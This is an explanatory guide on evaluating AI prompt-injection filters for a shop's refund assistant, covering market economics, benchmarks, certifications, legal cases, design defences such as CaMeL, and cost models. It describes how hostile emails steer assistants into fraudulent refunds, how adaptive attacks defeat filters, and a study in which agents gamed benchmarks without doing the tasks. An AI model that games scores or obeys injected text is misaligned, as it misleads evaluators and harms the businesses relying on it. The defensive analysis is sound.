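An organization can't hire a tester for every product on the market, so it has to draw up a shortlist using benchmark scores, certificates and expert opinions, many of which come from people with something to sell.

### Lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, who study the economics of security, retell his argument in a passage reprinted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). Suppose a town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are good and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are bad ("lemons") and worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers will pay at most the average of $1,500. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain and the price falls to about $1,000.

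The same could happen with filters. Say a good filter saves the shop $50,000 a year and costs its maker $30,000 to provide, while a bad one saves $5,000 and costs $3,000. If a share $q$ of the filters on sale are good, a shop that can't tell them apart should pay no more than

$$50{,}000q + 5{,}000(1-q).$$

This covers the good maker's costs only if $q$ is at least 5/9, or about 56 per cent. Below that, good makers lose money on every sale until they leave the market or lower the quality of their products.

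*A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) suggested that Akerlof's model explains why mediocre security products so often beat good ones. Schneier's example was Secustick, a memory stick whose maker claimed that it erased itself after several wrong passwords and that French intelligence had approved it. The website Tweakers.net found that it neither erased nor encrypted anything. Schneier admitted that he couldn't tell whether a rival stick he had been sent was any better. He also recalled that a hundred or more firewalls were on sale around 1990, and that the easiest to set up survived because buyers couldn't judge which were the most secure. Reviewers didn't help much, since they compared what was easy to count, such as the number of attack signatures in each product. Buyers of AI filters will see a similar figure when vendors quote the size of their attack libraries.

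### What if the seller doesn't know either?

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, accepts that buyers are badly informed but denies that sellers know much more. His example is a burglar alarm, whose owner can check that it beeps but not whether it will stop burglars. Even hiring a burglar to test the alarm would prove little, because the next burglar will look for a different gap.

Grigg sets out what a buyer would need to know. If a threat has probability $p$ and average cost $C$, and a product cuts the cost by a share $S$ and the probability by a share $s$, the benefit is

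$$b = Cp\,(S + s - sS).$$

A filter doesn't reduce the loss from a successful theft, so for the shop $S = 0$ and the benefit is $sCp$. The value of $s$ is hard to estimate because it depends on the type of attack, and the vendor doesn't know which type the shop will face. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard cut the success rate of a stock attack from 30 per cent to zero, so $s$ was 1. It cut the success rate of an adaptive attack only from 100 to 71 per cent, so $s$ was 0.29. The shop's everyday losses are about $58,000 a year, so the same filter would save it about $58,000 a year against the stock attack but only about $17,000 against the adaptive one.

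Practitioners still argue about this. The newsletter Venture in Security sided with Grigg in an article co-written by Mayank Dhiman, head of security engineering at the software company Notion.

The two accounts fit different facts about filters. A vendor knows which public collections it trained on, how many false alarms its existing customers report and how its own attack software fares against the product. If it keeps these facts to itself, it may be selling a lemon, but the shop can ask for them. How well a filter will withstand people who haven't attacked it yet is closer to Grigg's case. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke came with published tests showing attack success rates near zero, and many of their inventors were researchers with no product to sell, who presumably believed their own results. Asking for disclosure wouldn't have helped, because nobody had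 the information until someone ran the attacks.

### Signals that cost a bad vendor more

Buyers in a lemons market need a signal. Shostack + Friends' *Security Signaling* (2004) takes the idea from Michael Spence, who asked why students pay for education. Part of his answer was that employers learn something about people from their degrees. Grigg quotes Spence's condition that a signal separates good candidates from bad only if it costs the bad ones more.

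Suppose a vendor promises to pay the shop $50,000 if its filter fails an agreed test run by an outsider. The promise costs the vendor $2,500 on average if the filter has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and $30,000 if it has a 60 per cent chance. A vendor who knew the chance was 60 per cent wouldn't make the promise. One who didn't know might make it by mistake, but the shop would at least get the money if the filter failed. A questionnaire that vendors answer about themselves is about as easy for a bad vendor to complete as for a good one, so it's a poor signal unless someone checks the answers.

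Grigg thinks that when good signals are missing, buyers copy each other and settle on a common set of products that protects them from blame, whether or not it protects them from attackers. He quotes Anderson's remark that managers knowingly buy inferior products from big names because nobody gets fired for it. A vendor's list of customers may therefore be weak evidence that its product works.

### The case against a security meter

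*No Security Meter for AI*, the May 2026 paper that compared the field with software security in 1998, is mostly about benchmarks. As the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning summarises it, publishing a benchmark contaminates it, and each benchmark measures performance on a narrow task. But security is an emergent property of a whole system. Suppose two shops run the same model behind the same filter, but only one limits its payment tool to $100. Both would get the same score on any benchmark of the model or the filter, though a thief could do far more damage at the shop with no limit.

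In the press release from BIML (2026), McGraw complains that the industry used to treat penetration testing as a security meter when it was "just a badness-ometer that tops out at 'who knows?'" He thinks AI benchmark scores are worse.

The paper goes too far in one place, where its summary says that benchmarks don't work even for measuring capabilities. Its first recommendation is to use them to compare models on specific tasks, which would be worthless if they didn't work at all. The recommendation is more sensible, and buyers should adopt its condition of never treating a score as a security rating.

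MLCommons, an industry consortium, describes its jailbreak benchmark as a tool for monitoring a system over time, not a final score. The benchmark measures how often a system gives acceptable answers to hazardous prompts, first without jailbreaks and then with well-known public ones. MLCommons calls the drop the resilience gap. A system that falls from 95 per cent to 75 has a gap of 20 points. One that falls from 60 to 55 has a gap of only 5, but it gives fewer acceptable answers in both tests, so a buyer who sees only the gap could pick the wrong system.

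### Ten benchmarks that an agent could cheat

The paper's most striking evidence is BIML's report that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, got near-perfect scores on eight prominent agent benchmarks without completing a single task. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a larger version of this work in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* They built software that inspects a benchmark for ways to score without doing the work, then tries them. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on all but AgentBench, where it scored below 90 per cent.

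All ten benchmarks measure what agents can do, such as repairing software or using websites, not whether they resist attack, so the study supports BIML's point about security only indirectly. The study also shows what an agent could do rather than what agents usually do, though there are some real cases, including one that Wang and colleagues cite. The makers of a coding model claimed 81.4 per cent on a well-known benchmark, but the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers. Without those, it would have scored about 61 per cent.

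One of the two most common causes of false scores was a scorer that relied on information the agent could alter. The shop's own tests would have this flaw if the assistant could write to the payment log that the tester reads.

The attempt to repair the benchmarks is useful evidence about BIML's wider argument. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent fix each one, after which almost none of the original exploits worked. A fresh inspection found new exploits, and only four of the ten benchmarks had lost more than half of their exploitable tasks. The other six had basic design weaknesses that patching the code didn't fix, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same place. The four improved with each round of repairs, and after at most three rounds the software that guided the repairs could no longer exploit two of them. So a good benchmark is possible, but a clean result from that software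 still means "who knows?", because it may have missed other exploits.

### Do process scores predict anything?

BIML proposes instead to look at what an organisation does, following the example of BSIMM. The sixteenth edition of BSIMM, announced by Black Duck (2026), covers 111 organisations. Assessors interview each company and gather evidence of which activities it carries out. Black Duck's *AI Application Security* gives the number of activities as 128. According to Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Software Security Assessment Report*, BSIMM records what companies do without prescribing what they should do, and it includes an activity because several companies perform it.

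This doesn't measure security either, because a company could carry out eighty activities and still give its refund assistant an unlimited payment tool. An activity's popularity is also weak evidence that it works, particularly if Grigg is right that companies copy each other. BIML's second recommendation is to identify which activities, applied to which parts of a learned system, reliably reduce risk, so it evidently doesn't think anyone knows yet.

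In ordinary security, companies' opinions of their own controls seem to be nearly useless as evidence, but whether they have specific controls is more informative. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on Grigg's blog Financial Cryptography, quotes a Forrester survey in which almost every company rated its controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. The British government says that organisations with the controls of its Cyber Essentials scheme, a short list of basic protections, make 92 per cent fewer insurance claims. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to its security questionnaire with their later claims, and found that those that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Careful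 companies are probably more likely to adopt such controls and also less likely to have incidents for other reasons, so neither figure shows how much the controls themselves achieved.

Nothing comparable links a BSIMM score to breaches, and the model would struggle to provide it. Suppose 10 per cent of low-scoring companies have a serious incident in a year and only 5 per cent of high-scoring ones do. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about

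$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.10\times0.90 + 0.05\times0.95)}{(0.10-0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

companies in each group. BSIMM has 111 altogether, so it could miss a process that halved the risk.

 

Process still matters. A rule that a second person must check the network before every test would probably have prevented Irregular's accidents. A buyer learns more by asking whether a vendor has a rule like this, and to see its records, than by asking for a total.

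### What each kind of document attests

Buyers could easily misread the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model* (2026). It divides a company's security programme into twelve categories, such as governance, model security and incident response, each with five levels. The lowest level has no requirements and means that the company has not started. The alliance, an industry body, states that the model doesn't establish whether a particular AI project is secure. It also advises most companies against aiming for the top level in most categories, since the last step is often expensive and reduces risk only a little. A vendor that advertises level 4 is therefore describing its organisation, not its product. The rating may also be only the vendor's own opinion, because the alliance suggests starting with a half-hour self-assessment.

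The alliance has a separate catalogue of controls for individual projects and suppliers, and a standard questionnaire in which a supplier states which of those controls it has in place. The shop will find these more useful, provided it asks for proof of the answers that matter.

Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared* (2026) proposes that each claim should have a supporting document that a named person can produce within one business day, and that a claim without one should be left blank. Cycode sells software that generates such documents, but a buyer can apply the rule without it. The article also cites survey data in which 90 per cent of organisations claimed to know where they used AI, while 59 per cent confirmed or suspected unapproved uses.

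The best-known management-system certificate for AI certifies that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. An outside auditor checks that the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses its risks, keeps records and corrects problems. A vendor whose filter catches a third of attacks could pass if it manages the filter in an orderly way. The audit covers only the scope written on the certificate, which the shop should read because it may not include the product it wants to buy.

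Insurers pay when protection fails, so many won't sell cyber insurance to a company that lacks certain controls, such as a second login step. They usually rely on the applicant's own answers and look closely only after a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy, alleging that the company had overstated its use of a second login step, and the two sides then agreed to cancel it. Insurers know which ordinary controls go with fewer claims, but they have had little time to learn this about filters. Some would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The shop should therefore check whether its policy covers a refund that its assistant pays to a thief.

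| Document | What someone examined | Who usually checks it | What it tells the shop about a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity level | A company's security programme | Often the company itself | Almost nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How a company manages AI, within a stated scope | An outside auditor | That its maker follows a procedure when problems arise |
| Independent product test | One version, with certain settings, against certain attacks | A laboratory | How well that version did in that test |
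| Insurer's requirement | Whether the applicant has a given control | The applicant, then the insurer after a claim | That an insurer expects the control to reduce claims |

The product test is the only one of the four that examines the filter itself, so it is the most useful and also goes out of date the fastest.

### What happened with antivirus tests

Independent laboratories have tested antivirus products for decades, and laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives publish results several times a year. They count false alarms as well as missed malware, and they keep collecting new malware written by criminals. Prompt filters are harder to test because there is no comparable public supply of real hostile prompts, so testers have to write most of the attacks themselves or use old collections.

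In 2015 three well-run laboratories withdrew their certificates from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. It had submitted products that ran another company's detection engine, but most of its customers used versions with that engine switched off. A filter vendor could similarly submit a stricter setting than the one it sells, so a laboratory should obtain the product as a customer would.

Laboratories can also be wrong about a product. In 2017 the security firm CrowdStrike asked a court to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test of its software, and lost. Two years later NSS Labs withdrew the result as part of a settlement. It acknowledged that its testing had been incomplete and that it hadn't configured the product properly.

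The case closest to AI filters is Cylance, whose antivirus product used a learned model to tell malware from harmless programs. In July 2019, researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that they had found a single, general way to make the model rate malware as harmless. It worked on all of the ten most prominent malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal, said it affected one component of the product, and issued a fix.

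A test on ordinary malware, no matter how large, has the same limitation as a list of old attack prompts, and wouldn't have revealed this weakness. The episode also fits Grigg's account better than Akerlof's, because Cylance apparently didn't know about the flaw, and neither did BlackBerry, which had bought the company five months earlier for $1.4 billion and could examine it far more closely than any customer. Laboratory tests would still have helped a buyer rule out products that missed common malware or raised too many false alarms. They can do the same for filters, as long as the buyer doesn't treat a good result as evidence of how well a filter resists attackers who study it.

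### When a false claim breaks the law

American law gives buyers some help against exaggerated claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising and expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the product fails, so a vendor that advertises "blocks 99% of prompt injections" without a test to support the number could face FTC action even if the number turned out to be right.

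In November 2024 the FTC took action against Evolv, which sells weapons scanners to schools and stadiums and advertised their use of AI. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022 a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had missed. According to the complaint, staff then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 per cent. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. It agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

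An independent test had given some warning. The BBC reported in 2022 that Evolv's scanner had missed large knives in 42 per cent of 24 walk-throughs at a university testing centre, and that the public version of the centre's report left this out.

The FTC later settled two cases over products that are closer to filters. In December 2024 it alleged that IntelliVision, which makes face recognition software, lacked adequate evidence for its claim that nobody could fool its system with a photograph or video. In April 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53 per cent accurate on general text, and that the company had built the model to classify academic writing. Fomin found the same weakness in his own classifiers.

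None of these cases concerned a prompt filter, and the FTC is slow for a customer, since two years passed between the stabbing and the Evolv settlement. The shop would do better to write the restated claim into its contract, along with the right to end the contract if the filter doesn't meet it. Many contracts state that the written terms are the whole agreement, in which case a percentage on the vendor's website may not bind the vendor.

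### The right to test and to publish

Software licences often forbid customers to publish test results. Lawyers call such a term a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database tests in the early 1980s annoyed Oracle. These clauses sustain a market for lemons, in which buyers can't easily tell good products from bad, because each buyer has to find out separately that a product is bad.

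In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which then owned McAfee, from telling customers that they could not publish reviews without its consent. The court objected partly to wording that made the ban look like a legal rule. A better-drafted clause might be enforceable, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a ban is void.

Besides the right to run and repeat its own trial, the shop can ask for written permission to share the results with other buyers. The vendor has a fair interest in accuracy, as the NSS Labs case showed, so the contract could give it two weeks to check the configuration and reply before the shop shares anything. The contract could also keep the text of successful attacks private, since thieves could use it and other buyers mainly need the rates. A vendor that agrees before the trial to let the results be published sends the kind of signal Spence described, because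 a vendor with a weak product has more to lose from publication.

### Who gains from the criticism

Critics of filters have commercial interests too. Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* (2026) warns buyers about vendors who report accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent or higher, and suggests five questions to ask them, including whether anyone independent has validated the filter and how the buyer will keep testing it after installation. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it profits if buyers take those questions seriously. Gray Swan and Schulhoff, whose criticisms of the industry are harsher, also sell tests.

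Palit and Woods, and Waibl and colleagues, published figures that support much of the criticism made by firms that sell testing. But such a firm would probably recommend more testing no matter how good filters were, so its recommendation adds little to those figures. The firm's own measurements are more useful than its recommendation, especially where outsiders can repeat them.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Examples are Schulhoff's reassurance to most companies and the poor results that a team that included Google employees reported for Model Armor. Mindgard also says filters can be a valuable layer of defence, but this is weaker evidence because a firm that tests filters needs people to keep buying filters.

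McGraw's website lists a past connection with CalypsoAI, a filter vendor. That connection might have inclined him to defend such products, but he has argued against them. A shorter biography, published with the announcement of his November 2026 talk on the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's paper, includes his other former advisory roles but leaves out CalypsoAI. The omission may mean nothing, but it shows why a buyer should check more than one biography.

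BIML says it has no commercial stake in the AI systems it evaluates. In its press release, it names Ballistic Ventures, an investment firm that specialises in security companies, as one of its donors. It also quotes praise for the paper from Phil Venables, a partner at the firm, and discloses the link in the same sentence. Nothing suggests that the firm influenced the findings, but Venables' praise is not an independent review. McGraw, as a co-author of BSIMM, also has a reason to favour a similar approach to AI. A buyer can accept his criticism of benchmarks, which others have confirmed with data, and still ask for evidence that his alternative works.

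## Deciding what to buy and what to redesign

Even when honest evidence supports a filter, the shop has to weigh buying it against spending the money on changes to the assistant's tools, which its own programmers can make.

### Tightening the tools

The lookup tool can open any customer's record, but ordinary code could match each email to an account and let the tool open only that account's orders. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar restriction for customer service chatbots. Anyone can fake the sender's name on an email, so the reply tool should send replies only to the address already on the account.

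The payment tool could accept only an order number. It would take the price from the order record, pay only the card used for the order, and reject a second refund. A thief might still get a refund without returning the goods, but would have to buy something first and could recover no more than its price.

The shop can also limit total spending. The tool could issue any refund for which the warehouse has scanned a returned parcel, but stop after $5,000 of other refunds until a clerk has checked them. If the limit instead reset every midnight, a thief could take $5,000 a day.

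*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that software outside the model enforce a list of permitted tools for each task. A question about opening hours needs the reply tool but not the payment tool. The shop should fix the list before the model reads the message, for example by having customers choose a type of request on a web form.

The refund assistant doesn't run code. If the shop later lets it use code to analyse a spreadsheet that a customer attaches, the code should run in a sandbox that contains only that spreadsheet, holds no passwords and can't reach the internet. If the sandbox also had access to the order database, the results could include other customers' data.

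The shop could require a clerk's approval for every refund above $100. At 30 refunds a day, two minutes each and $40 an hour, this would cost about $14,600 a year. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so a clerk with 1,000 approvals a day would be poor protection. The clerk should also see the order and the warehouse scan from the shop's own records, because a thief's email may have influenced any summary the assistant writes.

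### Keeping the email away from the decision

These controls limit the damage after a model has followed a thief's instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues go further and propose that once a model has read untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs that aim to do this.

| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
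|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the wrong action chosen, if the text is part of the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of those calls, such as an email's wording |
| Map-reduce | Separate copies of the model each read one document and return something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
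| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads the outside data | Falsify what the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program before outside data arrive | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the earlier step, such as a search |

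The shop could combine several of these. A model without tools would read each email and fill in a form with the order number, one of six reasons, and whether the customer says the parcel is back. Ordinary code would check the form against the shop's records and decide. A second model would then write the reply from the form and the decision, without seeing the email. A hostile email could still lead to false statements on the form, but a dishonest customer could also submit false statements through the shop's website.

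Some customers won't fit the form, such as the bereaved customer who missed the deadline. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) notes that agents sometimes do worse at their tasks when a design like this removes context. If 1 per cent of the shop's emails went to a clerk for two minutes each, the shop would pay about $49,000 a year. But the assistant's accidental overpayments, at 50 a day and $40 each, come to $730,000 a year, so the shop would save $73,000 a year if taking amounts from the order record prevented a tenth of them.

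### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which extends the dual-model design to assistants that do more varied work. In the paper's example, which Willison (2025) repeats in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

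1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. The privileged model never sees the notes.
3. To extract the name and address, the program calls a quarantined model, which reads the notes but has no tools. The program can require an answer of a certain type, such as an email address.
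4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. It also tracks which values came from which others, so an address extracted from untrusted notes is untrusted too. These labels are the "capabilities" in the name.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the owner's rules. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the interpreter can ask the user before it sends anything.

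The first three steps resemble a design that Willison proposed in 2023, and they leave a gap. Someone who can edit the notes could get the quarantined model to return a false address for Bob, and the program would send the document there as planned. Labels and rules close this gap without anyone having to recognise the attack. However, *AutoDojo* (2026) points out that defences of this kind need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do.

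Schulhoff described CaMeL differently, as a system in which the assistant looks at the request and gives itself only the permissions it needs, such as permission to read email but not to send it. He concluded that the defence fails when a task requires both reading and sending. But CaMeL also checks where the recipient's address came from, so permission to send email doesn't let the notes choose the recipient. To his credit, he added a note on 10 February 2026 calling his description a mischaracterisation and saying that this type of attack does not work against CaMeL. Until then, a reader who trusted him as a critic of vendors could have dismissed a promising defence for a wrong reason, so buyers should check a sceptic's technical claims as they would a vendor's.

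### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Debenedetti and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an earlier figure of 67 per cent.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a worse result for CaMeL. In an adapted run, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, or 30 per cent. The paper promotes a rival system, which completed 59, and the adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. Still, a buyer shouldn't expect every installation to reach 77 per cent.

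AgentDojo may also make designs that plan in advance look more useful than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, and included some helpful instructions in the outside data. CaMeL was much less useful on these tasks. The filters PIGuard and Protect AI were too, because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones.

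CaMeL's security depends on its rules. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that falsify data instead of giving instructions. The attacks succeeded in 49.1 per cent of cases without a defence, 25.0 per cent with CaMeL but no rules, 23.1 per cent with normal rules and never with strict ones. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a case where a user told the assistant to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested, so without rules an attacker who controlled the file could bypass the separation.

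Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two sets of rules on AgentDojo. Both kept attack success below 1 per cent, but the agent completed 62.5 per cent of harmless tasks under one set and 33.2 per cent under the other. Rules that often ask the user for permission can also cause the same fatigue as other approval requests. Tallam and Miller add that a program can leak a secret indirectly, for instance if the number of requests it sends depends on the secret and an outsider can count them.

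Two follow-ups from 2026 extend the design. One of them, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), adapts it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The paper reports keeping up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models, using about 1.9 times as many tokens. The 57 per cent counts a task as solved if any of five attempts worked, and with a single attempt it fell to 28 per cent on the same tasks. A misleading web page could also make the agent follow the wrong branch of its own plan.

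The second follow-up, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), studied systems in which one agent gives work to another. It showed that an attack could still succeed when CaMeL protected each agent, because one agent passed untrusted text to the next as an instruction. On the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with it on each agent, and never when the agents also kept instructions separate from untrusted data in their messages to each other. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's inventors, co-wrote both follow-ups, so these limits were not reported only by critics.

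CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. At the shop, the request comes from a stranger, and if the privileged model read the email, the thief could write the plan. The shop would have to supply the request itself, and that request would be the same every time. Its programmers can therefore write the program once, as in the form design, and avoid most of the uncertainty about how well a model plans.

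### What a filter would save on everyday theft

Every input in this calculation is invented except the filter's detection and false alarm rates, which Palit and Woods measured for Lakera Guard on a public collection. Suppose the shop receives ten hostile emails a day, or 3,650 a year. If 1 per cent succeed and each success costs $200, the shop loses $7,300 a year. A filter that detects 70.7 per cent of attacks would save about $5,200 of that, assuming it catches the attacks that would have succeeded as often as it catches the rest.

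The filter also flags about 70 honest emails a day. At one minute each and $40 an hour, a clerk costs about $17,000 a year to review them, so the shop loses nearly $12,000 a year before it has paid for the filter. In general, the yearly benefit is

$$V = NpLd - \frac{365\,F\,t\,w}{60} - P,$$

where $N$ is the number of hostile emails a year, $p$ the share that would succeed, $L$ the loss from each, $d$ the detection rate, $F$ the number of false alarms a day, $t$ the minutes spent on each, $w$ the hourly wage and $P$ the filter's yearly price. The table changes some of these inputs and leaves out the price. It also leaves out the time spent on the seven real attacks that the filter flags each day, which would add about $1,700 a year.

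| Change from the first case | Saving from theft | Cost of false alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5,200 | $17,000 | −$11,900 |
| The filter detects every attack | $7,300 | $17,000 | −$9,700 |
| 5 per cent of hostile emails succeed | $25,800 | $17,000 | +$8,800 |
| 92.1 per cent detection and 30 false alarms a day | $6,700 | $7,300 | −$600 |
| 20 false alarms a day | $5,200 | $4,900 | +$300 |
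| Each review takes 15 seconds | $5,200 | $4,300 | +$900 |
| No review, and each blocked customer costs $1 | $5,200 | $25,600 | −$20,400 |
| No review, and each blocked customer costs 10 cents | $5,200 | $2,600 | +$2,600 |

With the other inputs unchanged, the filter breaks even if about 3.3 per cent of hostile emails succeed, or if it raises no more than 21 false alarms a day. Better detection alone can't make it break even, because preventing the whole loss would save less than review costs.

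Blocking flagged mail without reading it would block about 25,550 honest emails a year, at a cost that doesn't appear in the shop's accounts. The filter then saves the shop money only if each blocked honest email costs it less than 20 cents on average. If one blocked customer in 100 left, and each had been worth $50 in future profit, the average cost would be 50 cents. An automatic reply that sends people to a web form might bring the cost below 20 cents.

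If a fifth of hostile emails succeed, as assumed earlier, and each success costs $80, the shop loses about $58,000 a year. The same filter would then save about $41,000, which would easily cover the cost of its false alarms. The shop therefore needs to know how often attacks succeed without a filter, and its tester can measure that before the shop signs a contract.

### What a limit would save on a rare large theft

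Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a targeted attack that costs the shop $500,000. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. If the limit on payments caps the damage at $5,000, the expected loss falls to $500 a year, a saving of $49,500.

The 10 per cent is a guess, so the shop should check how much its decision depends on it. If the limit and the clerk's approvals together cost $20,000 a year, they pay for themselves as long as the chance is above about 4 per cent. Losses could also exceed the $5,000 cap if a thief stayed below the limit for weeks and nobody examined the payments.

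A filter might stop the targeted attack too. If the thief made a single attempt, a detection rate of 70.7 per cent would save $35,400 a year in expectation. But if the thief could make $k$ independent attempts, the filter would have to catch them all, and the expected saving would be

$$50{,}000 \times 0.707^k.$$

This falls to $12,500 after four attempts and $8,800 after five. With the $5,200 from everyday theft added, it would just cover the cost of the filter's false alarms if the thief gave up after four attempts, but not if the thief made five, and adaptive attackers often make dozens.

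The order of purchases matters because the two savings overlap. Once the payment limit cuts the expected loss to $500, even a filter that faces a single attempt can save only another $350 or so. A shop that bought the filter first might credit it with saving $35,400. A shop should therefore price the changes to its tools first, then estimate how much more a filter would save.

### When a filter is still worth having

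A company may be unable to change the system it needs to protect. It may have bought an assistant whose tools it can't restrict, or its programmers may need six months to rebuild one. Red Hat compares filters with web application firewalls, which can help protect applications that nobody can properly repair but don't replace secure ones. A filter can be a reasonable temporary measure in such cases if the company also limits the possible damage where it can, for example by lowering the refund limit.

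A filter may also be worth buying when its mistakes have minor consequences. If clerks already read every refund request above $100, flagging one adds almost no work. Schulhoff says that very specific filters may have some use, such as one that stops a chatbot from discussing competitors. The company can write down what counts as a violation, and an occasional miss does little harm.

### What monitoring adds

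In *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*, Vissers describes an email assistant that sorted messages by its owner's rules. An attacker could choose which rule it applied by adding a remark that looked like an ordinary comment, so a filter for hostile wording had nothing to flag. Vissers proposes learning how an agent normally behaves and raising an alarm when it uses an unfamiliar tool or moves data in an unusual way. His company sells such a product, and he gives no detection or false alarm rates for it.

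The refund assistant pays refunds all day, so one fraudulent refund would look normal, and only a series of them would stand out. An alert that sits in an inbox until Monday can't prevent losses over the weekend, so the software should stop payments itself or wake someone who can.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that logs also record approvals and refused actions. A sudden rise in refused payments could show that someone is testing the limits before any money is lost. The shop's programmers can start by counting refunds by account, amount and hour, without buying a new product.

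### Conditions to write into a purchase

If the filter still looks worthwhile, the contract should start with the restated claim and the shop's right to repeat the test and cancel if the filter fails. The shop also needs control over updates. The vendor could announce each new version two weeks ahead and keep the old one available for a month, so the shop can run both on the same mail before it switches.

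If the vendor learns of a general way to bypass the filter, it should tell the shop promptly, even if it has no fix yet. The shop could then lower its refund limit or send more requests to clerks.

Customers' emails contain addresses and sometimes medical or financial details. The contract should state where the vendor stores the emails, how long it keeps them and whether it may train models on them. The shop should also be able to export its logs, including the filter's scores, because it will need them for an investigation or to compare the filter with a replacement.

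Price terms can matter as much as the price. If a vendor charges per message, a thief who sends thousands would raise the shop's bill, so the shop should ask for a cap on the total charge. A one-year contract is safer than a three-year one because products and models change so fast. The shop should also name an employee who can switch the filter off if it starts blocking honest customers.

### When to test again

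A test result applies to the system that the tester attacked. These changes should trigger a new one:

| What changed | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the language model | How often attacks succeed with and without the filter, and the cost calculation |
| Product version | The vendor retrains the filter | False alarms on recent mail, and detection of new attacks |
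| Permission or source of text | The assistant may now change delivery addresses | The drawing of the system, and attacks through the new route |
| Owner | The manager responsible for the assistant leaves, or another company buys the vendor | Who answers alerts and approves exceptions, and whether the vendor will keep its promises |

Changing the model can reverse the decision about a filter. If a new model let 3 per cent of hostile emails succeed instead of 1 per cent, the filter would save about $15,500 a year, nearly enough to cover the cost of its false alarms. If the new model resisted more attacks, the filter would be even harder to justify.

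Suppliers sometimes change a hosted model without changing its name. The shop should ask for a fixed version where the supplier offers one, and run a small set of attacks every week to catch unannounced changes. The payment rules don't need weekly attacks, because the shop can test them automatically whenever a programmer edits the payment tool. The test can request a refund above the price, a second refund on the same order and a payment to a different card, and stop the release if the tool accepts any of them.
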